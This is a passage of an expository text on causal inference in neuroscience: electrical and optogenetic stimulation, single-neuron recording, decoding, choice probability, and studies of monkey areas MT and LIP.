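Stimulation can also block signals. Logothetis and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Electrical Microstimulation on Cortical Signal Propagation*, stimulated the lateral geniculate nucleus in monkeys. The fMRI signal rose in the part of the primary visual cortex (V1) that receives input from the stimulated site, but fell in the matching parts of later visual areas. Electrode recordings showed a short burst of excitation after each pulse, followed by long-lasting inhibition. When the team injected V1 with drugs that block GABA, the main inhibitory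 transmitter, the same stimulation raised the signal in all of the cortical areas. They concluded that stimulating the inputs to a cortical area silences its output. When stimulation changes behaviour, the cause may therefore be a temporary lesion one step beyond the stimulated site.

This blockage doesn't always occur. Klink and colleagues (2017) stimulated V1 itself in monkeys and found that both the brief excitation and the inhibition that followed it reached V4, a later visual area. The two results may be compatible, because current in V1 can directly excite the axons that leave it, and inhibition inside V1 can't prevent that, whereas a signal from the geniculate nucleus has to pass through V1's cells first.

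### Half a second of current in motor cortex

Most researchers who mapped motor cortex used pulse trains shorter than 50 milliseconds to find out which part of the body would twitch. Graziano and colleagues used 500-millisecond trains, usually at 200 pulses per second. A monkey's reach lasts about that long, as does the activity of a typical motor cortex neuron during the reach.

At one site in the first monkey, stimulation made the left hand close into a grip, turn towards the face and move to the mouth, which opened. This happened on every trial, wherever the hand had started. Of the 324 sites tested in this part of the brain, 279 (86%) brought some part of the body to a repeatable final posture when stimulated. Stimulating the same site could activate different muscles depending on the starting position. At one site where the elbow always ended up half bent, the current activated the biceps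 if the arm was straight and the triceps if it was fully bent. Across the cortex, the final positions of the hand formed a rough map of the space around the monkey, and this map crossed the border between the primary motor cortex and the premotor cortex in front of it.

Recordings at 50 of the sites found neurons that responded when something touched or approached a certain part of the body, and stimulating those sites produced a movement that would protect that part. Stimulating a site for the side of the head made the monkey shut its eye, grimace, turn its head away and raise its hand. Graziano and colleagues think it unlikely that the monkey was flinching from pain caused by the current, because the movement began within 33 milliseconds, the monkey went back to resting or eating as soon as the current stopped, and the same movements appeared under anaesthesia.

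Strick (2002) objected in *Stimulating research on motor cortex* that the high intensities made the results hard to interpret. The average threshold for a movement was about 22 microamps, but the team often used 100. By the square law, a current of four times the threshold reaches twice as far and excites eight times the volume. Longer trains also give activity more time to spread from cell to cell. However, the threshold was about the same for trains of 100 and 500 milliseconds, and both affected the same body parts. A short train started a movement, and a long train allowed it to continue.

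Strick also asked whether stimulating the cortex can reveal its function at all. In *Probing cortical function with electrical stimulation*, Graziano, Taylor and Moore replied that one should ask this about every method, and pointed to other work in which stimulation had succeeded. They argued that motor cortex works by influencing a network, so the spread of the signal is part of its function rather than an artefact.

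This is a good answer to the objection that any spread ruins the experiment. But it also makes the result harder to assign to the stimulated site, because the hand is moved by the network that the current enters there. Some of the team's observations suggest that the evoked movements lack part of what a normal reach needs. When an obstacle was in the way, the hand pressed against it, rather than going around it, until the current stopped. A monkey reaching for fruit stopped, moved its hand to the evoked posture, and reached for the fruit again afterwards.

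Stimulating the sites can produce coordinated postures, but it is still unclear whether their neurons normally specify postures. Graziano and colleagues caution that each site may influence a range of movements, and that current may evoke only the movement most strongly represented there.

### Distorted faces

Parts of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe, respond more strongly to faces than to other things. In *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012) studied a patient with electrodes over this region on the right side. They found two face-selective patches using fMRI and recordings from the electrodes. When they stimulated these patches, faces looked distorted to the patient.

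The controls make it unlikely that the current disturbed vision in general. Parvizi and colleagues report that objects looked normal during stimulation. Faces looked normal during sham stimulation and when they stimulated a nearby pair of electrodes that was not face-selective. The patient could still name famous faces on a computer screen. The current changed how faces looked, but the experiment gives no evidence that it impaired recognition.

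The team had passed current between the two patches, so they couldn't tell which one mattered. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* (2020) describes another patient, in whom they tested the patches separately. Only one site, in the rear patch, changed his perception. Stimulating two sites in the other patch, a centimetre away, had no noticeable effect, although they were face-selective too. During stimulation of the effective site, the patient said that one eye "became someone else's", and he saw a face even with his eyes closed. Distortion could mean that the current was merely disrupting the region, but seeing a face that isn't there suggests that the current can also produce face-like content.

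The effect of stimulation also depends on the hemisphere. In ten patients, five with electrodes on the left and five on the right, only stimulation of the right fusiform gyrus changed how faces looked. The left fusiform gyrus also contained strongly face-selective sites, but stimulating them produced other visual effects, such as flashes of light.

Even on the right side of the brain, the effect may not arise under the electrode. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (2024) reports on a patient with electrodes in many face-selective regions. Stimulating any of four regions weakened face-selective responses in several distant ones, including some in the other hemisphere. The influence ran both forwards and backwards along the temporal lobe. The distortion a patient sees in a face could therefore come from the stimulated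 region, another region, or a mismatch between them.

### When stimulation misleads

Researchers can test whether an effect arises away from the stimulated site by stimulating neighbouring sites, as Parvizi's team did, or by recording from connected areas while the current is on. They can also silence a suspected route. If the current then no longer changes the behaviour, its effect probably depended on that route.

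A perfectly confined current could still mislead if the part doesn't normally produce the effect, like B in the invented five-part circuit. The motor cortex of a walking dog may be a partial example. A finer electrode wouldn't help here. The researcher has to record from the part during ordinary behaviour and find out what happens without it. (Steering an artificial network raises the same difficulty.)

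The opposite mistake is to conclude from a lack of effect that a part has no role. Monkeys can detect a strong current in V1 with little training, but *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that they need thousands of trials to detect weak currents there or to reliably detect stimulation in later visual areas. According to Histed, Ni and Maunsell (2012), in *Insights into cortical mechanisms of behavior from microstimulation experiments*, animals and people can learn to detect stimulation anywhere in the cortex. An untrained monkey's failure therefore doesn't show that a later visual area plays no part in seeing. The current may have produced a pattern that the rest of the brain couldn't use. A trained monkey's success is also ambiguous, because the monkey may have learned to use a signal that meant nothing to it before. Partly for this reason, researchers often apply current while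 the animal judges a real stimulus and look for a bias in its judgement, as in the experiments on the visual area MT described later.

The choice of measurement can also hide an effect. Single pulses of a tenth of a millisecond at face-selective sites made six patients slower at detecting distorted faces, but not less accurate.

### Light instead of current

Optogenetics solves some of these problems. Researchers can use light to make cells fire or to silence them, depending on which protein they have put into the cells. Passing fibres from cells without the protein do not respond, so researchers can stimulate one type of cell without stimulating its neighbours.

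In *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, Sullivan (2016) quotes the neuroscientist Michael Häusser's claim that researchers can prove necessity by switching neurons off and sufficiency by switching them on. She objects that they rarely measure what happens in the areas between the stimulated cells and the behaviour. Her objection applies to light as much as to electrical current, because a firing neuron affects every cell it connects to, however precisely the light was aimed. For example, *Optogenetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex drives activity* (2023) found that light applied to V1 in macaques also drove activity in the visual association cortex.

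Ordinary optogenetics also makes many cells fire together, because the light reaches every cell in its path that has the protein. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* (Papaioannou and Medini, 2022) reviews a more selective version. Researchers first image a group of neurons to see which ones respond to a stimulus, then use a programmable device to split a laser beam into many small beams, each aimed at a chosen cell. Recent versions can control hundreds of neurons. This comes much closer to replaying a natural pattern, although Papaioannou and Medini warn that off-target effects remain.

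Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020), in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, trained mice to respond when light activated neurons in the brain area that handles their whiskers. The mice could detect activity in only about 14 neurons. But the 14 may not have acted alone, since strongly driving even one excitatory neuron can recruit about 2% of the excitatory cells around it and 30% of the inhibitory ones. The experiment sets a lower bound on the activity a trained mouse can detect, but it is weaker evidence of how many neurons the mouse uses to feel an ordinary touch.

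As with silencing, light may act on only some of the intended cells, and Bell and Bultitude add that it is also difficult to get the virus into the cells and have them make the protein. A lack of effect may therefore be due to these problems rather than the part's role. Few optogenetic studies in monkeys have changed behaviour, although electrical stimulation routinely does.

Repeated stimulation can also change the circuit. In mice, researchers used light to make a group of neurons in the visual cortex fire together repeatedly. The neurons became a lasting ensemble, and stimulating individual members could later activate the whole group.

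## Recording from single neurons

Researchers who drive neurons with light or current risk changing the circuit they want to study. A recording electrode avoids this risk because it sends no current into the tissue. When a neuron fires, charged particles cross its membrane and the voltage in the surrounding fluid changes for about a thousandth of a second. A fine electrode tip beside the cell picks up the change, and an amplifier makes it large enough to see on a screen. Bechtel recounts that Adrian and Detlev Bronk also connected their amplifiers to loudspeakers so they could hear each spike as a click.

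The electrode's tip usually picks up several neurons at once. Their spikes differ in size and shape, so researchers use software to sort them into groups called units, and hope that each unit is a single neuron. They can check this because a neuron cannot fire again for a short time after a spike. If many spikes in a unit are closer together than that, the unit must mix several cells. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States, recorded from mice with Neuropixels probes, thin needles with hundreds of recording sites. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that sorting produced 621,733 units, of which only 75,708, about one in eight, passed the checks as well-isolated neurons.

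### Receptive fields, tuning curves and choice probability

A visual neuron's receptive field is the region of the scene in which a stimulus can change the neuron's firing. To map it, researchers show a small stimulus in one place after another and count the spikes. Meshulam and colleagues used a grid of 15 by 15 squares, each of which switched at random between white, grey and black. For each square, they averaged the neuron's firing over the 100 milliseconds after the square became brighter, and separately over the 100 milliseconds after it became darker. The receptive field lies where the averages are high.

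Stephen Kuffler mapped receptive fields in the retina with small spots of light. Some cells fired more when light fell on the centre of the field and less when it fell on the ring around it, and others did the opposite. These cells are less sensitive to uniform light than to a spot that just fills the centre. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) explains that when the sun goes behind a cloud, much less light reaches the eye from every object, but the cells' responses to the scene hardly change, which helps explain why a white object still looks white.

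A tuning curve plots a neuron's average firing rate against one property of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. Suppose a neuron fires 2, 8, 20, 8 and 2 spikes per second when a bar is at 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees. Its preferred orientation is 90 degrees. But bars at 60 and 120 degrees both produce 8 spikes per second, and a faint bar at 90 degrees might too, so nobody could tell from this neuron alone which bar was on the screen.

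Choice probability, a measure best known from recordings in the monkey's visual area MT, relates firing to what the animal decides. Suppose that an animal reports whether a pattern tilts left or right, and that the neuron fires more for right tilts. Researchers show the same ambiguous pattern six times. The animal chooses "right" on three trials, with 9, 12 and 15 spikes, and "left" on the other three, with 8, 9 and 10 spikes. They then compare every "right" trial with every "left" trial, which gives nine pairs, and count

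choice probability = (pairs with more spikes on the "right" trial + half of the ties) / all pairs.

The trial with 9 spikes wins one comparison, ties one and loses one, for a score of 1.5. The trials with 12 and 15 spikes win all three comparisons, for a score of 3 each. The total is 7.5 out of 9, or about 0.83. Someone who saw one trial of each kind and guessed that the animal chose "right" on the one with more spikes would be correct about 83% of the time. If the neuron's firing were unrelated to the choice, the value would be 0.5 on average.

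The stimulus has to stay the same. Otherwise, a clear right tilt would both raise the firing and lead the animal to choose "right", so the two would be correlated even if the neuron had no connection to the decision. Even with a constant stimulus, a correlation has several possible explanations. Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues (2021), in *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision*, describe two. Random fluctuations in the neuron may influence the choice, or a decision made elsewhere may feed back to the neuron. They note that choice probabilities keep growing for several hundred milliseconds after the stimulus appears and are often higher in later areas, which favours the feedback explanation. A neuron with no effect on the choice could also have a high choice probability if its fluctuations are correlated with those of neurons that do influence the choice.

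Gardères, Le Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Coexistence of state, choice, and sensory integration coding in barrel cortex*, add a condition for the first explanation. If choice signals in a primary sensory area feed the decision, they should align with how the area represents the stimulus. The team had mice compare vibrations on two neighbouring whiskers, and shifted the animals' judgements by silencing the patch of cortex for one whisker. The judgements therefore depended on this area, but not necessarily on its choice signals.

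### Hubel and Wiesel's accident

In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set out to extend Kuffler's work from the retina to the brain. They recorded from the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats, using Kuffler's equipment and stimuli. For about a month the cells did not respond to his spots and rings.

Hubel and Wiesel then recorded from one cell in a cat's visual cortex for nine hours. After three or four hours without progress, they were sliding a piece of glass with a black dot on it into the projector when the loudspeaker suddenly began clicking rapidly, which meant the cell was firing. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when this line was within a narrow range of orientations.

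Hubel writes that he and Wiesel took months to convince themselves that the cells' preference for certain orientations was not an optical artefact. They got their best evidence by pushing the electrode through the cortex and finding several cells, one after another, with different preferred orientations. A flaw in the optics would hardly change direction from one cell to the next.

They called some of the cells simple. A simple cell's receptive field has regions where light raises the firing and regions where light lowers it, with straight, parallel borders between them. The cell responds most strongly to a line that fits these borders, and usually much less if the line is moved sideways. Complex cells also need a line at the right orientation, but respond about equally wherever it falls in their field.

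Hubel and Wiesel proposed a wiring scheme to explain both. A simple cell gets its input from cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus whose field centres lie along a line. Suppose five of these centres lie along a vertical line, each cell contributes 1 when light falls on its centre, and the simple cell needs a total of at least 4 to fire. A vertical bar of light that covers all five centres makes it fire, but a horizontal bar covers only one and does not. A complex cell gets its input from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions, so it fires whenever any of them does.

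This scheme went beyond the recordings, which showed how cells respond but not which cells connect to which. A cell could give the same responses if it received excitation from all over its field and inhibition from cells that prefer other orientations. In 1981 Hubel still said the exact connections were unknown. The scheme fitted the anatomy of the cat, where simple cells lie mostly in the layer where the geniculate axons end. But in the monkey, the cells in that layer all seemed to have round fields like those of geniculate cells, and nobody knew what this extra stage was for.

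Hubel and Wiesel inferred how cells were wired from how they responded, and one of these inferences had to be revised. Some cells stop responding when a line becomes too long. Hubel and Wiesel named these cells "hypercomplex" because they believed the cells were the next stage after complex cells. Dreher later found cells with the same property that otherwise resembled simple cells, so a more elaborate response did not have to mean a later stage.

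### The choice of stimuli

A tuning curve can show only which of the tested stimuli a neuron prefers. If Hubel and Wiesel had stopped after a month, they might have reported that most cells in the visual cortex do not respond to visual patterns. Researchers naturally test visual cells with straight, parallel stripes. Van Essen and Gallant (1994, cited in Bechtel) showed that many cells in V4 prefer non-Cartesian patterns that few people would have thought to try, such as stripes that form circles or spirals.

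Random stimuli like the flickering squares reduce the need to guess. But they hardly ever form a spiral, so a cell that needs one might barely respond. Even a well-chosen stimulus can miss the cell's receptive field. In the mouse recordings, at most about 10% of the neurons in any visual area distinguished a stimulus on the left from one on the right, and Meshulam and colleagues suspect that many of the others had receptive fields elsewhere on the screen.

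A strong response can also lead researchers to label a cell too specifically. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that responded to small moving spots, and described some of them as bug detectors. The label makes sense because frogs eat bugs, but the recordings show that the cells respond to such spots whether or not they are bugs. Van Essen and Gallant prefer to think of visual cells as filters, because the cells give graded responses to many stimuli.

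### Information that nothing reads

Researchers often use decoding to find out what information a group of neurons carries. They train a classifier to tell from the neurons' activity which stimulus the animal saw, then test it on other trials. Probes do the same for artificial networks. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine an inference often drawn from decoding, which they call the decoder's dictum. It holds that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

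They argue that the dictum is false, because a classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. In their best example, an fMRI study decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from the human visual area MT+, although most cells in MT+ are tuned to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. This may be because V1's response to different directions varies on a coarse scale that fMRI can detect, while MT+'s does not. Decoding can also fail when an area does represent the information. Researchers could not decode the identity of faces from fMRI signals in the anterior face areas of monkeys, although recordings from single neurons had shown that these areas represent it strongly.

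Single-neuron recording avoids these errors, which arise because fMRI pools the activity of many neurons. It shares a more general problem, which is that decoding information from an area doesn't show what the area does with it. Everything an animal can see passes through its retina, so with enough electrodes and a powerful enough classifier, a researcher could in principle decode the identity of a face from there. That wouldn't show that the retina recognizes faces, because the information still has to change into a form that later areas can use.

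Linking the activity to behaviour makes the inference stronger. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues describe, people judged shapes in a scanner. Researchers could decode a shape's category from early visual areas whether or not people answered correctly, but from the lateral occipital cortex only when they answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this insufficient, and recommend testing whether the activity's detailed structure predicts behaviour. For instance, if the activity for an object lies far from the classifier's boundary between two categories, people should categorize the object quickly, and experiments have found that they do. This is better evidence, but a copy of the signal that no other part reads, like C in the invented five-part circuit, would pass the same test.

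### Signals almost everywhere

Researchers used to record from a few areas where they expected to find a signal. Such studies can show that an area has a signal, but not how unusual this is. The International Brain Laboratory's brain-wide map covers 279 areas, recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to move the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one led to a burst of noise and a short wait.

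With so many neurons, some will appear to follow the task by chance. Slow changes make this worse. If a probe gradually shifts in the brain while the mouse grows tired, the firing and the behaviour will both drift over the session and correlate, even if they are unrelated. For the stimulus, the team generated artificial sessions, typically 200, with the same statistics as the real one. They then measured how well the neural activity predicted the stimuli in these sessions, which the mouse had never seen. To count as a real effect, the activity had to predict the actual stimuli better than it predicted the artificial ones.

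After controlling for the other variables, they found that the side of the stimulus affected only 0.5% of neurons in the first 100 milliseconds. The upcoming choice affected 4% in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, with the strongest signals in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum. They could decode the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 regions in the main analysis, and could tell whether the mouse had been rewarded using activity from nearly any region. The reward signal may largely reflect licking, since much of it rose and fell with the tongue about ten times per second.

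Flies resemble mice in this. Researchers can set off behaviours such as courtship or egg laying in flies by activating small groups of neurons. But *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports that walking comes with far more activity than is necessary to produce it, including in primary sensory areas.

So an area with a signal may still be unnecessary for the task. Zatka-Haas and colleagues tested this in a similar task, in which mice turned a wheel towards the stronger of two patterns or held it still if no pattern appeared. They imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex and used electrode recordings from 5,898 cortical neurons. In other sessions they silenced one of 52 sites with light, from the moment the patterns appeared until the mouse responded. The table compares the recordings with the effects of silencing.

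| Area | Neurons that signalled a pattern on the opposite side | Neurons that signalled an upcoming movement | Effect of silencing one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 25.2% | 2.8% | Choices shifted away from the opposite side |
| Secondary motor cortex | 5.6% | 12.0% | Choices shifted away from the opposite side |
| Primary motor cortex | Few or none | 15.3% | Slightly slower wheel turns |
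| Primary somatosensory cortex | Few or none | 20.1% | None found |

(The light spread too far to separate the primary visual cortex from its neighbours, so the effect in the first row is for the visual cortex as a whole.)

Silencing the primary motor and somatosensory areas didn't make the mice hold the wheel still more often, even with almost three times as much light, although the recordings alone would suggest that these areas start the movement. Across the cortex, the effect that silencing a site had on left and right choices depended on how well the site's activity signalled the pattern.

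Brief pulses of light to the visual cortex impaired performance until about 130 milliseconds after the patterns appeared, and pulses to the secondary motor cortex did so until about 174 milliseconds. In both areas, the impairment also ended close to the time when the pattern was easiest to decode. The later cutoff for the secondary motor cortex makes it unlikely that silencing this area worked through an off-target effect on the visual cortex, which was no longer needed for the task by then.

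The team then built a model that predicted choices from a weighted sum of the activity in the two areas. They fitted the weights only to the imaging data, and simulated silencing by setting one area's activity to zero. The model predicted that silencing the visual cortex would make mice turn the wheel the wrong way more often, and that silencing the secondary motor cortex would not. A further experiment gave results close to both predictions. This is much better evidence than a map of signals, because the model predicted the effects of an intervention that was not used to fit it.

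The results for the primary motor and somatosensory areas are harder to interpret. Zatka-Haas and colleagues silenced one site at a time, so other areas, including the same area in the other hemisphere, may have compensated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent in another mouse task. When researchers briefly silenced a frontal area on one side while mice were preparing a movement, its preparatory activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the movement was due. Another possibility is that the motor cortex controls details of paw movements that the cameras missed.

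The map by Meshulam and colleagues shows that choice signals are not confined to a few systems. They conclude that this rules out a model in which only a limited set of systems supports a given behaviour. But if "supports" means that the behaviour depends on these systems, recordings can't establish that dependence, as the motor cortex in the other experiment shows. The team says that the data cannot determine whether the different systems make specific contributions. The silencing experiment doesn't settle this either, because it reached only the surface of the cortex, and the map's strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum.

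### One neuron or many

A researcher who examines neurons one at a time can miss information that several of them carry together. In a population code, the combined activity of many neurons represents something that no single neuron needs to represent clearly.

Two invented neurons, N1 and N2, share a fluctuation from trial to trial. N2 fires 10, 14 or 18 spikes whether or not the stimulus is present. N1 fires the same number as N2 when the stimulus is absent and 2 more when it is present. N2 alone gives no information about the stimulus. N1 alone is not much better, because its counts are 10, 14 or 18 without the stimulus and 12, 16 or 20 with it. Comparing all nine pairs as before, N1 fires more with the stimulus in six, which gives 0.67. But N1 minus N2 is always 0 without the stimulus and 2 with it. A researcher who discarded N2 as unselective would lose the information needed to interpret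 N1's count.

Real neurons can behave somewhat like this. Hu and colleagues cite Rigotti and others (2013), who could still decode task variables from a population of prefrontal neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. In *Neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving rats*, Zhang and Zador (2023) found that single neurons responded to varied mixtures of task features, but that groups of only 5 to 40 units were enough to decode both visual and non-visual variables reliably.

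However, decoding from a population makes it easier to find information that the brain doesn't use. A classifier can learn to subtract N2 from N1 even if no neuron does so. Decoding also makes related variables harder to tell apart. In the brain-wide map, it found signals of the stimulus in more regions than single-neuron tests did, but the analysis didn't control for the choice, which usually matched the stimulus, so some of the additional regions may carry the choice instead. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the relevant unit as a hypothesis. If a single neuron is selective, researchers should check whether the population still carries the information without it, and if a population carries the information, they should check whether a few of its neurons are enough.

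### What recording can rule out

Recording lets researchers observe a brain that has not reorganized after a lesion or been stimulated into an artificial pattern of activity. The probe damages some tissue on its way in, and in many experiments the animal is under anaesthesia or cannot move its head, but the disturbance is usually small compared with the loss of a brain area.

Recording can also refute claims about what information a part has. Hubel and Wiesel found that spots of light that drive geniculate cells well had hardly any effect on many cells in the visual cortex. This ruled out the possibility that visual cortex cells respond much like the geniculate cells that send them signals, although Vernon Mountcastle had found such a similarity for touch. A negative result like this is most convincing when the same stimulus clearly drives the previous stage.

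Timing can also rule out a role. In mice turning a wheel left or right, many neurons in the secondary motor cortex, a plausible place for choosing the direction, signalled it only after the movement had started. Those signals came too late to have selected the movement. Just 24 of the 1,062 neurons that Zatka-Haas and colleagues analysed there predicted the direction beforehand. They suggest that these few might belong to a less common type of cell that sends its axon to the midbrain and hindbrain. Testing whether the choice depends on those cells would require silencing them while leaving their neighbours active.

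## Two brain areas studied with all three methods

Neuroscientists have recorded from, stimulated and silenced two areas of the monkey's cortex while the animals made the same kind of decision. One is the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area where more than 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of motion. The other is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal lobe, which contains neurons that stay active while a monkey plans a saccade to a particular place. The three methods give largely consistent evidence about what MT contributes but conflicting evidence about LIP, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret the LIP results.

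### The random-dot task

A monkey keeps its eyes on a fixed point while dots flicker inside a circle elsewhere on the screen. Each dot lasts a moment before a new one replaces it. Some of the new dots appear a fixed step away from the old ones, always in the same direction, and the rest appear at random places. Coherence is the percentage of dots that take the fixed step. At 100% coherence all the dots drift one way, and at 0% they have no overall direction. The monkey reports which of two opposite directions it saw by making a saccade to one of two targets, and gets a drink if it is right.

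Researchers make the task harder by lowering the coherence. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, define a monkey's threshold as the coherence at which it answers correctly on 82% of trials. They designed the display to provide as little useful information as possible to neurons that aren't selective for direction, so a monkey would need neurons like those in MT to do well.

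### From a patient to the electrode

Slides from UC San Diego describe a woman who lost the ability to see motion after a stroke. When she poured coffee, she could see the cup's colour, shape and position, but the coffee looked like a frozen waterfall. The slides attribute this to damage to MT, but human injuries seldom allow such a precise conclusion. *The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* reports that the damage in LM, a much-studied patient with impaired motion vision, covered the region where MT lies in humans, neighbouring cortex and the white matter underneath. Injuries to the parietal cortex can also disturb motion vision. Patients therefore could not show whether MT was the critical area.

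Newsome and Pare (1988), in *A selective impairment of motion perception*, made much smaller lesions in monkeys by injecting a nerve-cell toxin into the part of MT that handles one region of the visual field. The toxin usually destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of cortex. The next day, one monkey's threshold for dots in that region was three to eight times as high as before. Its threshold on the other side of the visual field had not changed, so tiredness or reduced thirst could not explain the result. It also judged the orientation of faint, stationary stripes in the affected region as well as before. A second monkey showed the same pattern.

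These lesions showed that the monkeys' performance depended on MT, but not what MT contributed. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might only supply a steady, nonspecific drive to another area that holds the direction signals. Otchy and colleagues, who studied birdsong, call such a role permissive.

To find out whether MT's signals were good enough for the task, they recorded from 60 MT neurons in two monkeys while the monkeys performed it. For each neuron, they placed the dots in its receptive field and moved them at its preferred speed, either in its preferred direction or in the opposite one. They calculated how well an observer could do the task if the observer compared this neuron's spikes with those of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. The observer always chose the direction preferred by whichever neuron fired more.

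The calculation is like the one for choice probability, but it sorts trials by the direction of the dots rather than by the monkey's answer. Suppose a neuron fires 30, 40 and 50 spikes on three trials with motion in its preferred direction, and 20, 30 and 40 on three trials with motion in the opposite direction. Of the nine possible pairs, the preferred direction has the higher count in six and the same count in two. Counting each tie as half gives 7 out of 9, or 78% correct. The neuron's threshold is the coherence that gives 82% correct, so this coherence would be slightly below it.

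One recorded neuron had a threshold of 4.4% coherence, while the monkey's threshold on the same trials was 6.1%. For 76% of the 60 neurons, the two thresholds were within a factor of two. MT therefore has enough information about direction for the task, which makes a purely nonspecific drive much less plausible. But the monkey might have ignored this information and used a similar signal from somewhere else.

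A relationship between MT neurons' firing and the monkey's choices would be some evidence that the monkey uses MT's signals. Britten and others reported a weak one in 1996. Katz, Yates and colleagues later measured a mean choice probability of 0.54 in MT neurons (*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, 2016). A choice probability alone doesn't show whether the neurons influence the decision.

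### Changing the monkey's answer

Stimulation was a more direct test of whether monkeys use MT's signals. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to respond most strongly to the same direction of motion, so an experimenter who finds a suitable site can activate many cells that all signal, say, upward motion. If the monkey relies on those cells, stimulating them should make it answer "up" more often.

Salzman, Britten and Newsome published this experiment in 1990. They applied a current of 10 microamps while the dots were showing on a random half of the trials, at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkeys' answers at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it shifted them towards the direction that the stimulated cells preferred. Newsome and colleagues express the size of the effect as the change in the dots that would have had the same influence. The current was equivalent to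 an extra 7.7% coherence at one site and 20.1% at another.

Earlier experiments showed that current can spread, and the team could not say exactly which cells it excited. But the effect depended on the site as expected. In one case, two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them biased the monkey in opposite directions. The effect shrank greatly or disappeared when the team showed the dots outside the receptive field of the stimulated cells. The direction of the saccades also varied widely from site to site, so the current was probably not just pushing the eyes towards one target.

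*Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions* (Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen, 2003) reported that stimulating MT made monkeys faster when they chose the preferred direction of the stimulated cells and slower when they chose the opposite one. The researchers concluded that the rest of the brain treats MT activity as evidence for one direction and against the other. In another experiment, monkeys could sometimes decline to judge the motion and take a small but certain reward instead, which they did mostly when the motion was weak or brief. Stimulation changed how often they took this sure bet, much as a real change in the motion's coherence would have. That effect is hard to explain if the current merely gave the monkeys a habit of looking at one target.

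Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the monkeys judged the dots partly from direction signals in MT. Newsome and colleagues are careful not to claim that all, or even most, motion perception depends on MT. They had chosen a display that suits MT and adjusted it for each group of cells they recorded or stimulated.

### Losses that fade

The first complication had already appeared in the lesion experiments, where monkeys with small lesions returned to their old thresholds within a week of daily practice. In another monkey, the team destroyed all of MT on one side. That monkey's thresholds never returned to their old level, but they did fall after the first week, so pathways outside MT must have made up some of the loss.

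How much an animal needs MT may also depend on what it has practised. Katz and colleagues cite Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008), who found that training monkeys to make fine discriminations changed MT's causal contribution to depth perception. Laboratory monkeys typically practise a task for a long time before researchers test their brains, so the results may not apply to an untrained monkey watching something move.

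Compensation can also be much faster than a week. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons in two monkeys over 23 sessions. The light was on while the dots were shown in a random half of the trials. It biased the monkeys against the cluster's preferred direction, the opposite of stimulation's effect. But the bias was small, and most sessions showed no reliable effect when the team analysed each session as a whole.

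In the ten longest sessions, the light shifted choices by the equivalent of 3.5% coherence during the first 500 trials, and by only 0.7% afterwards. The neurons had not recovered. If anything, the light suppressed them more strongly later in the session. (These figures come from trials on which the light reduced the cluster's firing by at least a quarter.)

The effect also depended on how long the dots lasted. The light shifted choices by 4.7% when they lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, but by only 0.6% when they lasted longer. This is odd because the light suppressed early activity equally in both kinds of trial, and they came in random order, so nothing in the brain could have distinguished them at the start. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that later areas detect the suppressed activity as unreliable and, within a few tenths of a second, begin to use other sources, either elsewhere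 in MT or in other visual areas, though they call this account speculative. The monkeys were not simply learning to avoid mistakes, since they earned slightly more rewards with the light on than without it.

The size of the silenced region probably matters. The light reached at most half a millimetre from the fibre's tip, so most of MT was still available. Katz and colleagues used muscimol to silence a ball of tissue about 2.5 millimetres in radius, and their monkeys remained severely impaired.

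### Choice signals without spikes

Silencing MT can also help explain its weak choice signals. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials, the voltage fluctuations that reflect the combined activity of many cells around an electrode. Muscimol stops the local neurons from firing, but signals from other areas still arrive and change the voltage. If the field potential still predicts the choice after muscimol, any remaining prediction can't come from local neurons influencing the decision.

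The team recorded from MT in two monkeys that judged moving dots, and from V4 in two others that judged shapes. For fluctuations between 30 and 70 Hz, the average choice probability was practically the same before the injection (0.526) and with the local neurons silent (0.521). For fluctuations between 70 and 150 Hz, it fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is chance.

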